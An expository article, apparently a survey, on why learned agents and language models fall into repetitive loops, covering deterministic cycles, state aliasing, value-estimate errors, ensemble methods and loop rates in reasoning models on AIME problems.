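# Degenerate loops in learned agents and the role of randomness in escaping them

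## What a degenerate loop is and why determinism produces cycles

A learned agent is a program that chooses actions from what it observes, using rules learned in training. Such agents play games, steer robots and, when the program is a language model, write text and operate software. All of them can fall into a degenerate loop, in which the agent repeats the same states, sentences or actions without getting closer to its goal, and does not stop by itself before its budget of steps or tokens runs out. The usual explanation is that an agent that always makes the same choice in the same situation repeats itself when that situation recurs, so the usual remedy is to add some randomness to the choice. This explanation is exact for small systems but much weaker for language models.

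In *PokeRL*, Mudireddy and Patibandla (2026) trained agents to play the opening of the video game Pokémon Red by reinforcement learning, which makes actions more likely when they lead to reward. The player has to leave a house, cross a small town and find tall grass. Some early agents instead paced back and forth between two tiles. Each step earned a little reward for movement, so nothing in the training discouraged this. The researchers counted an attempt at the task as a "loop episode" if the agent visited one tile more than ten times, or if a check for repeated button patterns fired more than twenty times. Before they added countermeasures, 41.2% of 1,000 episodes met this definition. An agent can cross a tile eleven times and still make progress, so some of these agents were probably inefficient rather than stuck.

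### States, policies and the closed loop

The state is everything about the current situation that affects what happens next. In the game, this includes the map, the player's position, and any open menu. A policy, written π, is the rule the agent uses to choose an action based on what it observes or remembers. A deterministic policy always chooses the same action given the same input, while a stochastic policy draws its action from a probability distribution. The Pokémon agents had stochastic policies, but a policy that puts nearly all its probability on one button behaves much like a deterministic one.

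The environment has a rule too. If it is deterministic, a function f gives the next state for each state and action. Zhong and Ye (2026), in *Policy Iteration Is Not Polynomial for Deterministic Markov Decision Processes*, write the two rules together, in effect, as

s(t+1) = f(s(t), π(s(t))).

In a deterministic closed loop of agent and environment, the state determines the action and the action determines the next state, so the starting state determines everything that follows. *The Irrational Machine* (2025) describes about the smallest possible example of how this can go wrong. In a pocket of two cells, A and B, the rule "pick the slightly better neighbor" sends the agent from A to B, back to A, and so on without end.

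### Why the sequence must repeat

A terminal state is one that ends the episode, such as the goal. Suppose the environment has N non-terminal states and the agent takes N steps without reaching a terminal state. Its record then has N + 1 entries, s(0) to s(N), but there are only N possible states, so by the pigeonhole principle at least two entries must be the same state.

If s(j) is the first repeated entry and s(i) is its earlier occurrence, the policy chooses the same action at both, and the environment responds with the same next state, so s(j+1) = s(i+1). By the same reasoning, s(j+2) = s(i+2), and so on, so the agent repeats the same cycle forever. The i steps before the cycle are the lead-in, and j − i is the period. The lead-in and period add up to at most N, so an agent of this sort that has not reached its goal after N steps never will, however many more steps it is allowed.

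Take six rooms, with the goal in room F.

| Room | Doors lead to | The policy goes to |
|---|---|---|
| A | B | B |
| B | A, C | C |
| C | B, D | D |
| D | E, F | E |
| E | C, D | C |
| F | (goal, episode ends) | – |

From A the agent visits A, B, C, D, E, C, D, E, C and so on. The lead-in is A, B, with length 2, and the cycle is C, D, E, with period 3. The first repeat comes at step 5, the latest the proof allows with five non-terminal rooms. On every pass the agent reaches D, which has a door to the goal, F, but takes the door to E. The policy is badly wrong only in D, but because it is deterministic, the agent repeats that error on every pass and never reaches F. If the policy took the door to F with probability 0.1, that would be its escape probability, the chance of leaving the loop on one pass, and the agent would need ten passes on average to escape.

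The guarantee of a cycle rests on assumptions that often fail:

- **No noise in the environment.** If the floor in D is slippery and the agent sometimes slides into F, the same state and action no longer have the same result. The process is then a Markov chain, in which the current state fixes only the probabilities of the next one. The noise has to be of the right kind, though. If it only ever moves the agent among C, D and E, the agent visits those rooms in a varying order and still never gets out.

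- **No memory outside the state.** For an agent with memory, the true state is the room plus the contents of the memory. A return to C with a different memory is not a repeat, and an agent that keeps count of its steps never repeats at all. Memory of fixed size brings the guarantee back in principle, but 64 numbers of 32 bits each already allow 2^2048 different contents, so the bound on the number of steps is useless.

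An agent can loop even without the guarantee. *VisGym* (2026), a collection of test environments for models that take in images and text, includes a run in which the language model Claude Sonnet 4 navigates a 9 × 9 maze. A move left failed at step 9, and the model tried left again at steps 11, 13 and 17. It did much the same with "up". The record of past moves was longer each time, so strictly speaking no situation recurred. An agent can also see too little of the state to distinguish situations that need different actions. This problem, called state aliasing, makes cycles more likely than the number of states alone suggests.

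### Useful cycles and degenerate ones

In a task without an end, such as a courier's daily round, a cycle is exactly what one wants. Tranos and Proutiere (2021), in *Regret Analysis in Deterministic Reinforcement Learning*, work this out for environments with deterministic transitions. Every deterministic policy that depends only on the current state ends in some cycle C, and its long-run reward per step is the average over that cycle:

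g = (1/|C|) × (sum of the mean rewards on C).

The best achievable average also belongs to a cycle, and at least one such cycle visits no state twice. A cycle that repeats a state can be split into simple cycles that don't. Its average is a weighted average of theirs, so at least one of them has an average at least as high.

Finding that best cycle can take a very long time. Howard's policy iteration is a standard planning method that improves the choice in every state at once in each round. Zhong and Ye construct environments in which, for a number of rounds exponential in the number of states, every policy it produces leads from every starting point to a cycle with a worse average than the best one, even though the method is working as designed. These are worst cases built for the proof, and ordinary problems may take far fewer rounds.

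A repeating cycle is degenerate only when it makes no progress, so identifying one requires a measure of progress. *The Irrational Machine* detects a loop when, over a recent window of steps, positions repeat with a period of at most three, the distance to the goal hardly falls, and the agent keeps returning to cells it has just left. This works well enough in a small grid, but it misses longer cycles, and in many tasks nobody knows the distance to the goal. A bad measure can even count a loop as progress. In the Pokémon experiments, pacing between two tiles earned a positive average movement reward, and the designers called it a failure only because they wanted the agent to do something else.

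### Limit cycles in agents that succeed

In the six rooms, a cycle is a list of rooms. Where states are continuous, like a robot's joint angles or the numbers inside a neural network, a trajectory can also start close to a cycle without being on it. If nearby trajectories return to the cycle, it is a limit cycle. Walking is a familiar example, because a person who stumbles slightly returns to the same gait.

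*Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports limit cycles in agents that had learned their tasks well. The agents used recurrent policies, which are neural networks that carry a vector of numbers, the hidden state, from each step to the next as a memory. The tasks were 10 × 10 mazes, in which the agent saw only the 3 × 3 cells around it, and games from Procgen, a benchmark that generates new levels automatically. Each time the agent finished an episode successfully, the experimenters returned it to the start without resetting its hidden state. After some rounds the agent settled on a route, and its hidden state traced the same closed curve every round. This happened with several network architectures and two very different training methods.

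A closed curve is not yet a limit cycle. *Embodied World Models Emerge from Navigational Task in Open-Ended Environments* (2025), on a similar maze agent, makes the point that finding a loop does not prove that it attracts anything. The test is to disturb the system. Li and colleagues ran each policy alongside a "shadow" copy with a tiny change to its state, and tracked the distance δ between the two runs. Their finite-time Lyapunov indicator is essentially the average, over K steps, of

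log(δ(t+1) / δ(t)).

A negative value means the runs draw together. At −0.1, for example, the gap between them shrinks by about a tenth per step. A positive value means they drift apart, and a value near zero means the gap barely changes. With K = 1,000, the values for trained policies clustered below zero, while those for networks with random weights were positive.

When Li and colleagues disturbed the hidden state more strongly, by adding random noise in the middle of a run, the trajectory usually left the curve briefly and came back. In two Procgen games, Bossfight and Bigfish, it stayed off the curve for much longer and returned even partially in only some levels. Enemies, projectiles and fish in those games move independently of the agent, so the agent's observations never settle into a regular pattern.

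There is good evidence that training shapes the cycle and that returning the agent to the start does not produce it alone. The experimenters replayed one round's observations repeatedly to the network, starting from 100,000 randomly chosen hidden states. Many settled into stable orbits, but most of those orbits produced wrong actions that would not have led to the recorded observations, so they could not have sustained themselves in a real maze. The self-sustaining orbits formed a few isolated clusters, and random networks had none. It is not known whether agents in tasks without resets also settle into cycles.

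If a stuck agent's loop is also a limit cycle, the same contraction that returns a successful agent to its route after a small disturbance would return the stuck one to its loop. Small random disturbances may therefore fail to free the agent, and escape would require one large enough to carry it out of the region from which trajectories return to the loop. This is an inference, because Li and colleagues studied only successful agents.

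### Language models as finite machines

A language model runs a closed loop of its own. It works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given the text so far, the network computes a score z(i) for every token i, turns the scores into next-token probabilities, picks a token, appends it, and starts again from the longer text. The state is the text, and the policy is the rule for picking the next token. The probabilities come from

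p(i) = exp(z(i)/T) / Σ exp(z(j)/T),

where the sum runs over all tokens j and T is the temperature. With three tokens that score 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities at T = 1 are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. At T = 2 they are flatter, 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19, and at T = 0.5 they are steeper, 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. As T approaches 0 the top token takes all the probability. Always choosing that token is greedy decoding, or "temperature 0", and it makes the model a deterministic policy, give or take small numerical differences between runs.

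The cycles are easy to see when the state is a single sentence. In *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models*, Geng, Mohamed and colleagues (2026) asked models to rephrase a sentence, then fed back only the result with the same instruction, fifty times. Under greedy decoding, the output typically reached a fixed point (a sentence that comes back unchanged) or a short cycle within a few rounds. Qwen2.5-7B alternated between "We begin with a prologue" and "We start with a prologue". With sampling at temperature 0.7, most chains from GPT-4o-mini were still producing some new sentences after 450 rounds.

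New wording can hide a cycle, however. In *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) compared each paraphrase with the one two rounds earlier, on a scale where 1 means identical. In English, the averages ranged from 0.60 for Llama 3 70B to 0.86 for Qwen2.5-7B, and the alternation persisted even when the prompt or the model changed between rounds. They attribute it to how easily a paraphrase can be reversed, as when "start" becomes "begin" and then "start" again. There are so many possible sentences that the pigeonhole principle doesn't guarantee a repeat within fifty rounds, so this reversibility explains the short cycle better than the finite state space does.

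In ordinary generation the state is larger still, since the model reads everything in its context window, the K most recent tokens at most. Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models as Markov Chains*, prove that any such model with a vocabulary of V tokens is equivalent to a Markov chain whose states are all the texts of up to K tokens. There are

V + V² + … + V^K = V(V^K − 1)/(V − 1)

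of them, or roughly V^K. Each state leads only to texts that extend it by one token, and once the window is full the oldest token drops out. With two tokens and a window of three there are 14 states, few enough for Zekri and colleagues to tabulate every transition of a small trained network. For GPT-3, OpenAI's model of 2020, they put the number of possible transitions at about 10^9632.

They also use this to explain repetition. At any temperature above zero, the chain has a single stationary distribution, a set of long-run frequencies for its states that does not depend on the prompt. They suggest that reaching this distribution should send the model into a deterministic loop, but that does not follow.

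A Markov chain at its stationary distribution keeps moving at random among its states, so it looks like a loop only if a few states hold nearly all the probability. Their toy network is also evidence against explaining loops as convergence to this distribution. Models typically repeat themselves most at low temperatures, but the network converged more slowly as the temperature fell. It took about 30 steps at temperature 2 and 300 at temperature 1, and had not converged after a million steps at 0.2.

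The pigeonhole argument also fails to explain why a model starts repeating a paragraph after a few hundred tokens. Until the window is full, every state is one token longer than the last, so no state can occur twice. With a window of 100,000 tokens, the argument doesn't apply to the first 100,000. After that, it guarantees a repeat only within on the order of V^K steps, where V is the vocabulary size and K is the window length in tokens. That is the worst case. A rule picked at random on N states typically repeats after about 1.25 × √N steps, but for GPT-3 that is still around 10^4814. Even a model that saw only the last two tokens, with a vocabulary of 50,000, would by this estimate run for about 63,000 tokens before repeating.

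Real models can start repeating far sooner, while their context is still growing and no state has recurred. The cause must then lie in how the next-token probabilities respond to the text already in the context. One possible cause is self-reinforcement, in which a phrase becomes more probable because the model has already repeated it.

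## How reinforcement-learning policies become trapped

Reinforcement-learning agents that play games or steer robots don't write text that they could copy, so their loops need another explanation. These loops seem odd at first because, by a basic theorem, such an agent needs only a deterministic policy.

The theorem is that every finite Markov decision process (MDP) has an optimal policy that is deterministic and depends only on the current state. In an MDP, the agent sees the whole state, and the probabilities of each next state and reward depend only on the current state and action. A reward that arrives t steps later is multiplied by γ^t, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1, and the return is the sum of these discounted rewards. Let Q*(s, a) be the best expected return after taking action a in state s. A policy that mixes actions gets a weighted average of these values, which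 can't exceed the largest of them, so mixing can't do better than always taking the best action. If the only reward is for reaching the goal, the optimal policy also doesn't loop, because a loop earns nothing and any route to the goal earns something.

The Pokémon agents that paced between two tiles don't contradict this, because their pacing earned reward. Three common causes of looping under a sound reward are that the agent cannot see the full state, that its estimates of Q* are wrong, and that it trained on too few environments.

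### Two situations that look the same

A corridor has three cells, with the goal in the middle cell and a wall at each end. The agent starts in the left or right cell with equal probability, and the two cells look identical to it. Walking into a wall leaves it where it is. The rule "always go right" reaches the goal in one step from the left cell, but from the right cell it keeps the agent walking into the wall forever, which is a cycle of period 1. "Always go left" fails in the same way from the left cell, and an agent without memory has no other deterministic policy.

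Now let the agent go right with probability p. It needs 1/p steps on average from the left cell and 1/(1 − p) from the right cell. Over both starts the average is

½ × (1/p + 1/(1 − p)) = 1 / (2p(1 − p)),

which is smallest at p = 1/2, where it equals 2. At p = 0.9 it is already 5.6, and it grows without limit as p approaches 1.

Training can hide this trap. Q-learning is a standard method that estimates Q* from experience and then always takes the action with the highest estimate. In *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes*, Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan (1994) prove that Q-learning still converges under state aliasing if the agent explores with a fixed random policy, but to values that average over the states it confuses. In the corridor, with a reward of 1 for the goal, γ = 0.9 and exploration by coin flips, both actions get the same value V,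 which satisfies

V = ½ × 1 + ½ × 0.9 × V,

so V is about 0.91. The true return of "always go right" is 0.5, because it earns 1 from the left cell and 0 from the right. The estimate is too high because the update assumes that after a bump the agent is equally likely to be in either cell, when it is certainly still in the right one. The exploring agent also never gets stuck, so its experience doesn't contain the loop that the finished policy will fall into.

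Singh and colleagues use a still smaller example to show how much a deterministic policy can lose. The agent has two actions and cannot tell the two states apart. Action A always leads to the first state and action B to the second. The reward is R for a step that changes the state and −R for a step that doesn't. An agent that always picks A can receive R only on its first step, and it receives −R on every step after that. With R = 1 and γ = 0.9, the returns are as follows.

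| Policy | Return |
|---|---|
| Always A, or always B | −8 at best |
| Toss a coin at each step | 0 on average |
| Alternate A and B | 8 at worst |
| See the true state | 10 |

A larger R widens every gap in the table, so the difference in return between a stochastic memoryless policy and the best deterministic one can be arbitrarily large. The gap between the stochastic policy and a policy that sees the full state grows in the same way, so randomness recovers only part of the return lost to aliasing.

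The best mixture of actions is often uneven. *Periodic agent-state based Q-learning for POMDPs* (Sinha, Geist and Mahajan, 2024) describes a problem with three states that look alike to the agent. One action gives a reward of −1 in the first state, 0 in the second and 2 in the third, while the other gives −0.5 in every state. With a discount factor of 0.9, the best fixed mixture takes the second action with probability about 0.39. That probability depends on the rewards and transitions, so a designer who doesn't know them can't simply set it in advance.

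In another example from Sinha and colleagues, randomness hardly helps. The agent walks along an endless row of numbered cells and sees only whether its cell's number is odd or even. In each cell, one action earns a reward of 1 and moves the agent forward, while the other gives a reward of -1 and sends it back to cell 1. The right action varies along the row in a way that the agent can't tell from odd and even alone. The best deterministic policy cycles through cells 1, 2 and 3 for a return of 4.02, against 10 for an agent that knows its position. Sinha and colleagues searched over random mixtures and found a negligible difference, presumably because any wrong action undoes all the agent's progress. A deterministic policy that also followed a repeating nine-step schedule reached 9.61.

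These problems are tiny and built to make a point. *Experimental Results on Learning Stochastic Memoryless Policies* (Williams and Singh, 1998) tests somewhat larger ones. In a grid world with 11 states and only six distinct observations, the learned stochastic policy earned a reward of 0.047 per step, against 0.024 for the best deterministic memoryless policy. The agent sometimes slips sideways in that world, which probably frees the deterministic policy from some of its traps. In a second problem, the policy assigned jobs to three servers while seeing only the type of the waiting job. Randomness raised the share of jobs placed from 87% to 95%, but this gain has little to do with loops, because it comes from sending some jobs to a less suitable server so that the suitable one doesn't fill up.

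### A false peak in the value estimates

An agent that sees the whole state can still loop if its value estimates are wrong. Suppose a corridor has cells numbered 1 to 6, and the agent receives a reward of 1 for entering the goal in cell 6. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, the correct value of cell 5 is 1, and the value of each earlier cell is 1% lower than that of the cell after it. A greedy agent enters the goal from cell 5 and otherwise moves to the neighboring cell with the higher learned value.

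| Cell | True value | Learned value | Greedy move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.961 | 0.96 | right |
| 2 | 0.970 | 0.99 | right |
| 3 | 0.980 | 0.98 | left |
| 4 | 0.990 | 0.98 | right |
| 5 | 1.000 | 1.00 | right |

From cell 1 the agent moves to cell 2 and then to cell 3. There it turns back, because cell 2 has a value of 0.99 and cell 4 has 0.98. From cell 2 it returns to cell 3, because cell 3 has a value of 0.98 and cell 1 has 0.96. It moves back and forth between cells 2 and 3 until its budget runs out, although from cell 4 it would go straight to the goal.

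Every estimate in the table is within about 0.02 of the true value. Such small errors matter because a greedy policy depends only on which neighbor has the higher estimated value, and the true values of cells 2 and 4 are only 0.02 apart. The closer γ is to 1, the smaller the error needed to reverse their order. Tasks with distant goals need a γ close to 1, so they are the most prone to such reversals.

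An agent that kept learning would escape the loop on its own. Each move from cell 2 to cell 3 pulls the value of cell 2 toward 0.99 × 0.98, or about 0.97. If every update closes a tenth of the gap, cell 2 falls below cell 4 after seven passes, and the agent moves on to cell 4. But developers usually freeze a policy before they deploy it, and then nothing corrects the false peak. Exploration noise could still free the agent. One random step to the right from cell 3 is enough here, though escaping a wider peak would take several in a row.

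When values are stored separately in a table, an error affects only its own entry until updates spread it. A neural network uses the same weights for many states, so correcting one value can disturb others. Q-learning also takes the maximum over noisy estimates, which favors overestimates like the one that turned cell 2 into a false peak.

### Too few training environments

An agent that sees the whole state and has learned the right action in every training level can still get stuck in a new one. *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme et al., 2021) explains this as another kind of state aliasing. The explanation uses the partially observable MDP (POMDP), an MDP in which the agent cannot see part of the state.

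Let D be the agent's training data. Many different worlds M could have produced that data, and each has some probability P(M | D). Now imagine that chance draws one of these worlds at the start of a test episode and keeps it fixed until the end. The agent sees its state s but not which world it is in, so the full state is the pair (M, s), and M is hidden. Ghosh and colleagues call this the epistemic POMDP, because the hidden part comes from the agent's own lack of knowledge. If the prior probabilities over worlds are right, the expected test return of a policy π is exactly its return in this POMDP:

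J(π) = average of J_M(π), with M drawn from P(M | D).

The theorem about deterministic policies holds inside each world M but not for the mixture of worlds. When two worlds need different actions in the same visible state, the agent faces the same problem as it does in the two cells on either side of the goal.

Ghosh and colleagues demonstrate the problem using a guessing game. The agent sees a picture of a clothing item and must choose which of ten categories it belongs to. After a wrong guess, the agent receives a reward of −1 and guesses again for the same picture, up to 20 guesses in total. They trained a deep Q-network (DQN), a neural network that learns by Q-learning, on 10,000 pictures. On new pictures its first guess was often right, but when it was wrong, the agent repeated that label on every remaining turn. Training did not discourage this, because a policy that has memorized the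 training pictures never needs a second guess.

Two simple variants of the agent did better on new pictures and performed equally well in training. One followed the DQN for its first guess and then guessed at random. The other worked by elimination, trying labels from most to least likely. After a wrong first guess, the repeating agent makes 20 errors, the random guesser makes about nine on average, counting the first, and the eliminating agent makes at most nine.

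The best policy for an agent that cannot remember its guesses is to pick each label with a probability proportional to the square root of the chance that it is correct. Suppose the agent in the three-cell corridor starts in the left cell 80% of the time. Under this rule, it goes right with probability 2/3 and takes 1.8 steps on average. Going right 80% of the time, to match the odds, takes 2 steps on average, the same as tossing a coin. The square-root rule spreads the choices more evenly than matching the odds does, because an unlikely case takes many steps if the agent almost never tries the action that case requires.

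Where the randomness goes also matters. In a second example from the same paper, the agent descends a binary tree, choosing left or right at each of n levels. The goal is either the leftmost or the rightmost leaf, with equal probability, and any other leaf sends the agent back to the top. A deterministic memoryless policy follows the same path on every pass, so at best it reaches the goal in half the cases and loops forever in the rest. The best memoryless policy tosses a coin at the top and then keeps going in the same direction, reaching the goal in two passes on average.

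Randomizing at every level takes more passes. With ten levels, an agent that tosses a coin at each one needs 1,024 passes on average. An agent that tosses a coin at the top and then takes a wrong turn 10% of the time needs about five. With 50 levels, that second agent needs about 350, while an agent that randomizes only at the top still needs two. The tree is an extreme case, but many real tasks also require a long sequence of steps in which a single mistake ruins the whole attempt.

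### Randomness where the agent is uncertain

Nobody can compute P(M | D) for a video game, so Ghosh and colleagues approximate it with an ensemble. Their method, LEEP, trains four policies on overlapping random selections of the training levels. It then combines them by giving each action the highest probability that any member gives it, and rescaling:

π(a | s) = max_i π_i(a | s) / Σ_b max_i π_i(b | s),

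where the sum runs over all actions b. Suppose there are two members and two actions. If both members put 0.9 on "left", so does the combined policy. If one puts 0.9 on "left" and the other 0.9 on "right", the combined policy tosses a coin. A penalty in training pulls each member toward the combined policy, so that disagreement remains mainly where the members' different training levels support different actions.

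Ghosh and colleagues tested LEEP on four Procgen games, training on 200 levels and testing on new ones. It clearly beat PPO, a widely used reinforcement-learning algorithm, on Maze, Heist and Dodgeball, and matched it on BigFish. When trained on only 50 levels of Maze, PPO scored below a random policy on the test levels, while LEEP did not. An ensemble without LEEP's penalty beat PPO but did worse than LEEP. The team did not count loops in these experiments, so it is unclear how much of the better generalization came from escaping cycles.

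The wider test came from Zisselman, Lavie and colleagues (2023), in *Explore to Generalize in Zero-Shot RL*, who ran all 16 Procgen games with the original LEEP code. They also introduced their own method, ExpGen. Its ensemble acts only when enough of its ten members agree on an action. Otherwise a separate policy takes over, which they trained to visit as many different states as possible. These are some of the scores on new levels:

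| Game | PPO | LEEP | ExpGen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 5.6 | 6.6 | 8.3 |
| Heist | 2.4 | 4.5 | 7.4 |
| BigFish | 2.9 | 4.9 | 6.0 |
| Miner | 7.8 | 1.1 | 8.0 |
| BossFight | 7.4 | 0.5 | 7.7 |
| StarPilot | 24.9 | 3.2 | 31.0 |

Of the 16 games, LEEP beat PPO only in Maze, Heist and BigFish. In StarPilot it scored 5.3 against PPO's 29.0 even on the levels it had trained on, so it had failed to learn the game in the first place. In Maze and Heist the agent has to find its way between walls, and a wrong action usually only wastes time. In StarPilot and BossFight the agent is under fire, and a hesitant or random move can end the episode. This may be why LEEP did so badly in those two games, though Zisselman and colleagues didn't test that explanation.

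The ExpGen paper tested whether random actions are enough. On Maze, replacing the exploring policy with random actions whenever the ensemble disagreed lowered the score from 8.3 to 6.2, so most of ExpGen's advantage over PPO on that game came from exploring systematically. An agent taking random actions tends to revisit the same few cells, while the exploring policy takes it to new ones.

ExpGen still needs some randomness, because switching between two policies can itself create a loop. The exploring policy may take the agent from one state to another where the ensemble agrees on an action that leads straight back. To prevent this, Zisselman and colleagues draw the number of exploring steps at random each time.

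Ensembles can also help without adding randomness. Weltevrede, Spaan and colleagues (2025), in *How Ensembles of Distilled Policies Improve Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning*, train a single agent, copy its behavior into several fresh networks, and average them. For deterministic policies and environments related by symmetries such as rotation, they prove a bound on the loss in new environments that tightens as the ensemble grows. In their experiments, ensembles copied from varied data generalized significantly better than the original agent. So part of LEEP's gain may come simply from better decisions in new levels.

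### What memory can replace

In most of the examples above, an agent with a little memory does better than one that randomizes. In the three-cell corridor, it goes right, then left if it is still in the corridor, which takes 1.5 steps on average. In the two-state problem it alternates, in the guessing game it rules out wrong guesses, and in the tree it tries one side and then the other. These policies are all deterministic, and in general the best policy with full memory in a POMDP can always be deterministic. Randomness helps the memoryless agent because that agent can't tell that it has just failed.

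In the grid world that Williams and Singh used, a method with memory earned a reward of 0.12 per step, about two and a half times as much as the stochastic memoryless policy. It took 400,000 training steps to reach that reward, while the memoryless policy trained for 100,000.

However, memory has to reach back far enough. Sinha and colleagues describe a T-shaped maze in which the agent learns at the start whether the goal is up or down, then walks along a corridor of 2n identical cells to the junction. If it remembers only its last m observations and actions, m must exceed 2n, or the agent won't know which way to turn when it arrives. They also found a deterministic policy that avoids this requirement by using only a clock that counts to three. The agent waits one extra step at the start if the goal is down. It then follows a fixed rhythm along the corridor, so it can determine which way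 to turn from the clock's value when it reaches the junction.

The practical alternative to a fixed window is a recurrent network, which learns what to keep from the whole history. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026) describes this as approximating the summary of past events that an optimal policy in a POMDP depends on. But training doesn't always teach the network to keep what would help in a new level. In experiments by Zisselman and colleagues, PPO with a recurrent memory scored 9.5 on the training mazes but 5.4 on new ones, slightly below the 5.6 it scored on new mazes without the memory.

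In another of their experiments, they hid the walls and the goal, so that the agent saw only its own position, and trained a recurrent policy on 128 mazes. It solved 85% of them but did no better than a random policy in new mazes, because it had learned to use its memory to recognize which training maze it was in and replay the route. Such an agent can bump into the same wall repeatedly even with the whole history available to it, much as Claude Sonnet 4 did in the *VisGym* maze.

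The training objective therefore has to reward the agent for using the history. In *Beyond Markovian*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) extend the argument of Ghosh and colleagues to language models that reason about mathematics. They point out that standard reinforcement learning can reach its optimum by memorizing the training answers, so the model has no incentive to learn how to recover from a wrong attempt. Their method, BARL, scores each reasoning step against several candidate answers and gives less weight to candidates that the rewards so far have made unlikely.

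In a toy task, the agent had to output a given symbol three times in a row within 29 steps. The symbol was 0 or 1 in training and 2 in the test. Agents trained the standard way memorized the two training solutions and mostly failed the test, while those trained with BARL learned to drop a triple that had failed and try another. On four mathematics benchmarks, the gains were much smaller. Compared with GRPO, a common training method for reasoning models, BARL raised average accuracy from 58.4% to 60.3% for one model, 63.5% to 65.1% for a second, and 58.9% to 59.3% for a third.

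Zhang and colleagues measured these accuracies with greedy decoding, so the improvement didn't depend on randomness at test time. They also proved that a policy that adapts to feedback can do exponentially better than one that doesn't, but the proof assumes that the agent learns after each attempt whether it was correct. A language model solving a mathematics problem usually doesn't get this feedback, and has to notice from its own text that an approach has failed.

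## Why reasoning models start to repeat themselves

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write a long chain of thought before it answers. On a hard problem, the chain usually contains several attempts, with restatements, checks and fresh starts in between. These interruptions return the model to something it has already written. If it continues the same way each time, it repeats itself until it reaches its token limit.

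In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often reasoning models repeat themselves. They attribute much of the repetition to errors in learning, meaning differences between the distribution of text a model was trained on and the distribution it learned. They describe two mechanisms that turn these errors into loops. The evidence for both is good in a toy task but much weaker in real models.

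### Loop rates under greedy decoding

The researchers gave nine open reasoning models the problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME, a US high-school mathematics contest. They generated 20 responses of up to about 30,000 tokens for each combination of problem, model and temperature. They counted a response as looping if it contained the same 30-token sequence at least 20 times. At temperature 0, the 20 responses differ only because of small numerical differences between runs.

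| Model | Looping responses at temperature 0 |
|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 76% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 49% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 37% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 54% |
| OpenThinker3-1.5B | 30% |
| OpenThinker3-7B | 10% |
| QwQ-32B | 4% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 43% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 45% |

The number in most of the model names is the model's size in billions of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the network. Within each family, larger models loop less. The larger Qwen and OpenThinker models also looped less on GPQA, a set of 198 difficult questions in biology, physics and chemistry.

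These rates depend somewhat on the definition. Counting any response in which a 10-token sequence appears 10 times raises QwQ-32B's rate from 4% to 49%, but when the researchers read the extra responses, nearly all were harmless, for example because a solution needed the same formula many times. Requiring 60 repeats instead of 20 barely changes the rate for the smallest Qwen model (72%) but lowers the largest model's to 22%, perhaps because its loops began later or each pass was longer. The measure also misses cycles of more than 1,500 tokens, because twenty passes don't fit into the token budget, and loops in which a model repeats an argument in new words.

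Models generally looped more on harder problems. The researchers ranked the 15 problems in each of the four exams by how often a model solved them at temperature 0.8, then compared the five easiest with the five hardest. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped on 51% of its responses to the hard problems and 13% of those to the easy ones. The two Phi-4 models looped more on the easy problems. They often found the answer, began to present it, and then endlessly repeated sentences like "We'll produce answer in plain text". They reached that point more often on easy problems, so at least some loops are not caused by difficulty with the mathematics.

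### What the gap between student and teacher implies

OpenThinker3 is a distilled model, or student, trained to imitate text written by a stronger model, its teacher QwQ-32B. Under greedy decoding, the 1.5B student loops in 30% of its responses, compared with 4% for the teacher.

A student that had learned the teacher's probabilities exactly would choose the same tokens and loop just as rarely, so the additional loops must come from places where the student's probabilities differ. Small differences are enough, as with the false peak in the value estimates, because greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, and a small difference can change which token that is.

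This argument is sound but nearly true by definition, because "errors in learning" covers every way a student can differ from its teacher. It doesn't explain why the errors should lead to repetition rather than a wrong answer, or why the teacher itself loops. The two mechanisms are meant to address the first problem.

### Hard steps lose probability to easy ones

Suppose at some point in a proof the teacher writes the correct next step with probability 0.7 and restates a known fact with probability 0.3. A greedy teacher always writes the correct step. The student can easily learn to restate a fact, but it can't distinguish the correct next step from other plausible ones at this point.

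Pipis and colleagues formalize this in their Proposition 3.1. There are n kinds of context, all equally common in the training data. In a context of kind i, the data contain the hard action a(i) with probability 1 − p and the easy action a(0) with probability p. The learner can't tell the kinds apart, so it has to use the same probabilities q in all of them. Training minimizes the average loss

−p log q(0) − ((1 − p)/n) × Σ log q(i),

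where the sum runs over the n hard actions. The minimum is at

q(0) = p and q(i) = (1 − p)/n.

The learner does best by matching how often each action occurs overall. The easy action is the same in every context, so it keeps its full probability p, while the remaining 1 − p is split evenly among the n hard actions. Greedy decoding picks the easy action whenever p > (1 − p)/n, or equivalently n > (1 − p)/p. This requires at least three indistinguishable steps when p = 0.3 and at least 20 when p = 0.05.

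This is the same problem as state aliasing, but the cause is different. The agent in the three-cell corridor couldn't see which cell it was in. The student has all the text it needs in its context but hasn't learned to use it, because the network is too small or because training failed to find the solution.

To see whether trained networks behave this way, the researchers built a task on a star graph, adapting earlier work by Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024). A start node connects by a single edge to a root, which has five branches, each ending in a leaf. One leaf is the goal. The network receives the list of edges, with random labels for the nodes, and the labels of the start and the goal. It must then write a walk from the start to the goal. In the training walks, each step moves toward the goal with probability 0.7 and jumps back to the start with probability 0.3.

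After the root, each node has only one way forward, so the network can look up the next step in the list. At the root it would have to work out which branch ends at the goal, and networks trained to predict the next token learn this very poorly on the larger graphs. A network that can't tell the five branches apart gives each a probability of 0.7/5 = 0.14, while the jump back to the start keeps 0.3. The greedy walk therefore alternates between the root and the start forever. A perfect learner would give the correct branch 0.7 and walk straight to the goal.

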